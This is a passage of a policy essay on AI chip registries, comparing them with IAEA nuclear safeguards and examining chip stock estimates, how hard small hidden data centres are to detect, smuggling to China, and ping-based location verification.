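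Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. Belfield expects it to rise, so that it applies only to the few largest models. Baker wants it to keep covering high-risk development as algorithms become more efficient, which could mean lowering it.

A changing threshold is easier to handle with a registry than with a treaty limit. If the registry records each chip's type, officials can recalculate, without collecting new data, how many chips would amount to a serious violation. The IAEA estimates how quickly a state could build a bomb by assuming a model secret facility, with standard times for processing one significant quantity. Experts from its member states helped to define that model. An AI inspectorate could define a model violation in the same way, but would have to revise it often. Deciding which chips to register is harder, because chips that seem too slow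 to include now could become useful later, and there would be no record of them.

### Objections to the nuclear model

Most published criticism targets an "IAEA for AI" or attempts to stop AI from spreading. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, Chatham House, 2023) and *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) set out the main objections. Only some of these objections also apply to a chip registry.

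Afina and Lewis argue that fear of nuclear war made the IAEA and the NPT possible, and that in 2023 there was no hard scientific evidence of a comparable danger from AI. Their argument is a reason to doubt that states would agree to an AI treaty. Baker partly agrees, and expects states to accept a smaller verification burden for AI than for nuclear weapons as long as they give AI security a low priority. A national registry that supports export controls doesn't depend on shared fear, because a government may want to know where its companies' chips have gone for ordinary trade and security reasons.

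Both pieces object that AI is a general-purpose technology. AI Frontiers points out that nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, whereas AI has uses across the economy, so restricting it would do much more economic harm. This is a strong objection to controls on who may have AI, but a weaker one to a registry, which only records who holds certain chips and doesn't limit permitted uses. The objection would be strong again if governments required registration to buy chips and then refused some buyers, as in the final phase of Belfield's plan.

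Afina and Lewis say that safeguards like the IAEA's would not work for AI because it is essentially software. This is a good reason to doubt that a registry could control finished models, but it doesn't show that hardware can't be counted. Klyman and Piliero also reject the nuclear template, yet they accept that advanced AI depends on finite physical inputs and that governments can control computing power. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that Sastry and colleagues take a similar position, borrowing the idea of controlling a physical input while accepting that chips are hard to detect and that trained models can spread. Afina and Lewis also point out that nuclear materials leave measurable signatures. This difference is a problem for a registry, because inspectors could not use such signatures to find undeclared chips.

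AI Frontiers also argues that AI has no "excludable" input, meaning one that suppliers can withhold from others as they can plutonium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly taken advanced NVIDIA chips to China on a large scale, and Chinese companies may in time match today's dominant producers. Smuggling is a serious failure for a system meant to deny chips to a country, but it is one of the things a registry is meant to detect, and a chain of custody would at least identify the last recorded holder. A registry would suffer more if production became less concentrated, because a new producer outside the system could add unregistered chips. Belfield judged in 2024 that an independent Chinese supply chain was years if not decades away, which would give a registry time to start but no permanent advantage.

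The article also argues that having even one nuclear weapon changes a state's position in the world, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. This is one more reason why chips have no natural significant quantity, but it also makes accounting easier, because a registry could tolerate small losses. Eight kilograms of missing plutonium might be enough for a bomb, while 100 missing chips out of 20 million would make little difference to any state's power.

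The most damaging objection is that advanced chips may become less important. If freely available models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, states will have less reason to amass chips, and better algorithms may reduce the need further. Belfield concedes much of this, writing that the case for all four proposed institutions would be much weaker if larger training runs stopped being worthwhile, or if algorithms or distributed training improved significantly. A registry could then record every chip accurately and still miss much of the activity that governments cared about. For now, the largest training runs depend on great numbers of advanced chips, so the objection is more a reason to doubt that a registry would stay useful than a reason not to start one.

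## Could a registry reveal chips that were never declared?

A registry starts with the chips that owners and sellers report. To find any others, inspectors need outside evidence, such as a seller's records that disagree with the buyer's, a satellite image or an informant. The need for such evidence became clear in 1991, when the IAEA learned that Iraq had been building secret nuclear facilities alongside the ones inspectors were visiting.

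### What nuclear inspectors missed

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, but in practice these agreements dealt only with known facilities. Baker reports that Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities under such agreements without the IAEA noticing. Specialists think the negotiators of the early 1970s left this gap because they expected national intelligence agencies to spot any secret plant and doubted that most states could build a complete fuel cycle. Baker found that the specialists offered little evidence for either explanation.

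Under a comprehensive agreement alone, the IAEA can request a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it rarely does so, usually only when it already has credible evidence of a violation. The Additional Protocol, drawn up after the discoveries in Iraq, makes access easier. A state has to report its uranium mines, the non-nuclear buildings on its nuclear sites, its centrifuge factories and its nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also take environmental samples anywhere else in the country, then look around and use instruments if the samples don't settle the question. A state that cannot grant access must try to satisfy them in another way, for example at a neighbouring location.

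The protocol helps inspectors follow up a suspicion, but they first need a reason to be suspicious. Reaching a conclusion can also take years. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether undeclared material existed in 60 of the 132 states that had both agreements in force.

North Korea gave the IAEA its initial declaration of nuclear material in 1992, and the first inspections showed that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. Inspectors could check the declaration because reprocessing leaves waste that they can analyse. Computing leaves no such waste, so the best check on an initial declaration of chips would be the records of the factories that made them.

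Baker examined Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran, the four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities. The IAEA's ordinary procedures did not start the investigation in any of them. In North Korea, Syria and Iran, tips from national intelligence agencies were the main or only reason the investigations began. In Iraq, inspectors had exceptional powers from the UN Security Council after the Gulf War.

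These four cases are a small sample, and almost all of them involved states without an Additional Protocol. Still, they suggest that a chip inspectorate would depend heavily on intelligence agencies too. The inspectorate would also give the agencies' findings more credibility, because other governments may find it harder to dismiss international inspectors than a rival's spies.

In Baker's reading, Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme while applying an Additional Protocol. Inspectors used the protocol to take samples at three suspected sites and found uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear facilities in June 2025, inspectors also lost access to its declared stock of highly enriched uranium. The IAEA last estimated the stock at about 441 kg enriched to 60%,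 or roughly ten significant quantities. In November 2025 it reported that it had been unable to verify the stock for five months.

Baker concluded in 2023 that the strongest form of safeguards had no known major failure. That still holds in a narrow sense after Iran's case, because the IAEA knew about the uranium and the loss of access was public. But Baker's conclusion concerns how well inspectors detect cheating, and Iran shows that a state can stop verification without deceiving anyone. The IAEA is then left with an old figure that nobody can confirm, and a chip registry would go out of date even faster.

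### The chips already sold

No country has made an opening declaration of its AI chips. The nearest substitute is a set of estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses them to show how much of the existing stock an international agreement would have to find. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to a particular company. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. The facilities it had identified from permits, company documents and satellite images held 15% of the total.

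Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but they are almost certainly H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power. Epoch AI calculates it by comparing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit operations with that of an H100, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies about 20 million worldwide.

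A registry would list physical chips, and the number of those could be quite different from 20.2 million. A calculation that treats the 20.2 million as physical chips could therefore misstate the registry's length and the number of random checks needed to find a given number of missing chips.

Global AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Epoch AI had catalogued more than 60 very large data centres with a combined capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of the deployed total. These figures imply a world total of about 44 million H100-equivalents, with at least 32 million outside the catalogued sites. The number outside is probably higher, because some of the catalogued data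 centres were still under construction.

Most of this computing power is not hidden. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own more than 70% of it, so a registry could cover most of it with reports from those five companies. It is often possible to tell which country chips are in without knowing which building houses them. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

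The "other" owners are also mostly ordinary businesses. They include smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects and research laboratories. CoreWeave, the largest of the smaller cloud companies, has 850 MW of active data-centre capacity. At the ratio Koopmanschap and Barten use, about 1 MW per thousand H100-equivalents, CoreWeave has about 850,000 H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the 3.36 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for.

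That million is not material unaccounted for (MUF) in the nuclear sense, because MUF is calculated from a verified inventory and nobody has yet counted the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates sales mainly from the revenue that chip vendors report when they deliver to their immediate customers, which may be server assemblers. It then divides the chips among owners using company disclosures and analysts' estimates. Its estimate for Google's own chips alone ranges from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a spread wider than the whole gap. The gap could therefore grow or shrink when an analyst revises an estimate, even if no chips have moved.

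A registry could turn these estimates into a real balance. Suppose factory and sales records showed deliveries of 1,000,000 chips of one model, but owners registered only 950,000. Inspectors would have 50,000 serial numbers to follow up, each with a last known buyer but no known location. The method works for any chip whose production and sales records survive, but it cannot reveal chips from a factory outside the system.

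### How small can a hidden site be?

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the rest of the system. An agreement also has to bring new chips under monitoring and prevent monitored chips from being used to break the rules. Both tasks remain manageable even if a violation needs few chips, because only a few factories make advanced chips and inspectors can monitor each declared chip individually. But hidden sites become harder to recognise as they get smaller, mainly because their cooling equipment starts to look ordinary.

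| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on a building of about 2,000 m² |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

The 10 MW limit comes largely from one test. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. Four data centres are too few to establish a precise limit, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers.

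Electricity records could help inspectors find undeclared chips, since a data centre draws steady power day and night. But so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Inspectors would also need the local utility to cooperate, which a government hiding chips is unlikely to allow. The number of candidates rises steeply if inspectors look for smaller sites too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

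All these limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest would be hard to hide.

Whether this is good enough depends on what the agreement forbids. Under the assumptions behind Shavit's estimates, 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about four months. Some proposals set much lower limits. The draft superintelligence treaty of November 2025 would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ operations. A site with 1,000 H100s, a tenth of the size that satellites can reliably find, could reach that limit in about 12 days.

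If a registry tracked every new chip, inspectors would need to search only for chips hidden before the agreement began, and those would gradually become obsolete.

### Smuggling as a practical test

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so its officials already have to look for chips that their holders are hiding. In the October 2026 interview *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a similar central estimate of 466,000. Their computing power equals about 660,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% of the world stock and about a third of China's total. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

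The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Indictments and press investigations describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. To estimate the rest, Epoch AI assumed that such evidence captures about a quarter of all diversion, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. It based these figures partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. A separate estimate, based on the number of black-market dealers in China and how much they sell, gave a similar total, but it also depends on guesses about sales that reporters never saw.

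Some of the best leads came from comparing two sets of records. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. The difference of 50,000 does not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of them went to China. Trade statistics also differ. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. This resembles the shipper/receiver difference in nuclear accounts, except that no registry shows which servers make up the gap.

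A registry would have to track each chip through several sales. Jacob Feldgoise, whom Tavenner interviewed, points out that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that each sale is an opportunity to divert it.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), judged methods of checking a chip's location by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four tests. In a ping, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,000 km away. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows, which is why IAPS's *Location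 Verification for AI Chips* considers this approach harder to fake than GPS.

CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. It concluded that location checks would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, at a price that was "feasible but non-trivial". It also warned that the checks have significant shortcomings that policymakers had paid too little attention to.

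Pings can show that a known chip is roughly where it should be, but they cannot find a chip that nobody enrolled. A chip that never had the necessary software will not respond. Neither will one that is switched off or disconnected, so a missing response could mean that the chip has been smuggled, has failed or is still in a warehouse.

Regulators also need to know where each chip is supposed to be. CSET recommends that a single body keep track of this and check each chip's location even after it changes hands, which would amount to a registry. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigned for the Chip Security Act, says that under an earlier version of the bill, companies would keep the location data themselves and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That would reassure companies worried about surveillance, but nobody could combine the records to look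 for chips missing from all of them.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Rehman wrote on 18 November that the final text of the annual defence act, which might include the bill, was due in December. Rehman objects that the bill's inspection option requires only "periodic" visits, which need not be random.

Smugglers have already exploited advance notice of inspections. According to an investigation by *The Information*, quoted in Allen's 2025 *Written Testimony* to a House committee, smugglers who learned that an inspection was coming copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other servers. The IAEA combines scheduled visits with randomly timed ones, normally with at least 24 hours' notice, which the Additional Protocol can reduce to two hours.

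Suppose a data centre could borrow chips to replace the missing ones for nine months of the year. It would pass any inspection it could plan around. Four visits on random dates would have a 68% chance of catching it, provided the notice was too short to bring the chips back. Random visits are less effective against forged labels, which the operator can leave in place all year, so inspectors would also have to check an identity stored in the chip itself.

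### Consolidating every cluster

The draft superintelligence treaty would make undeclared clusters easier to prosecute, but not to find. Governments would have 120 days to inventory their chip clusters and consolidate them in monitored facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of treaty proposals puts the draft's monitoring threshold at 16 H100s. After the deadline, keeping a larger cluster anywhere else would be a violation, whatever it was computing.

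Broken chips would count as working until the treaty's inspectorate had certified their destruction, so a false report of scrapping would not change a chip's status. The rule would also mean storing and guarding a growing stock of broken chips until inspectors arrived.

A cluster of 16 H100s is about 600 times smaller than the smallest site that satellites can reliably find. Enforcing the treaty's threshold would therefore require sales records, informants and national intelligence agencies.
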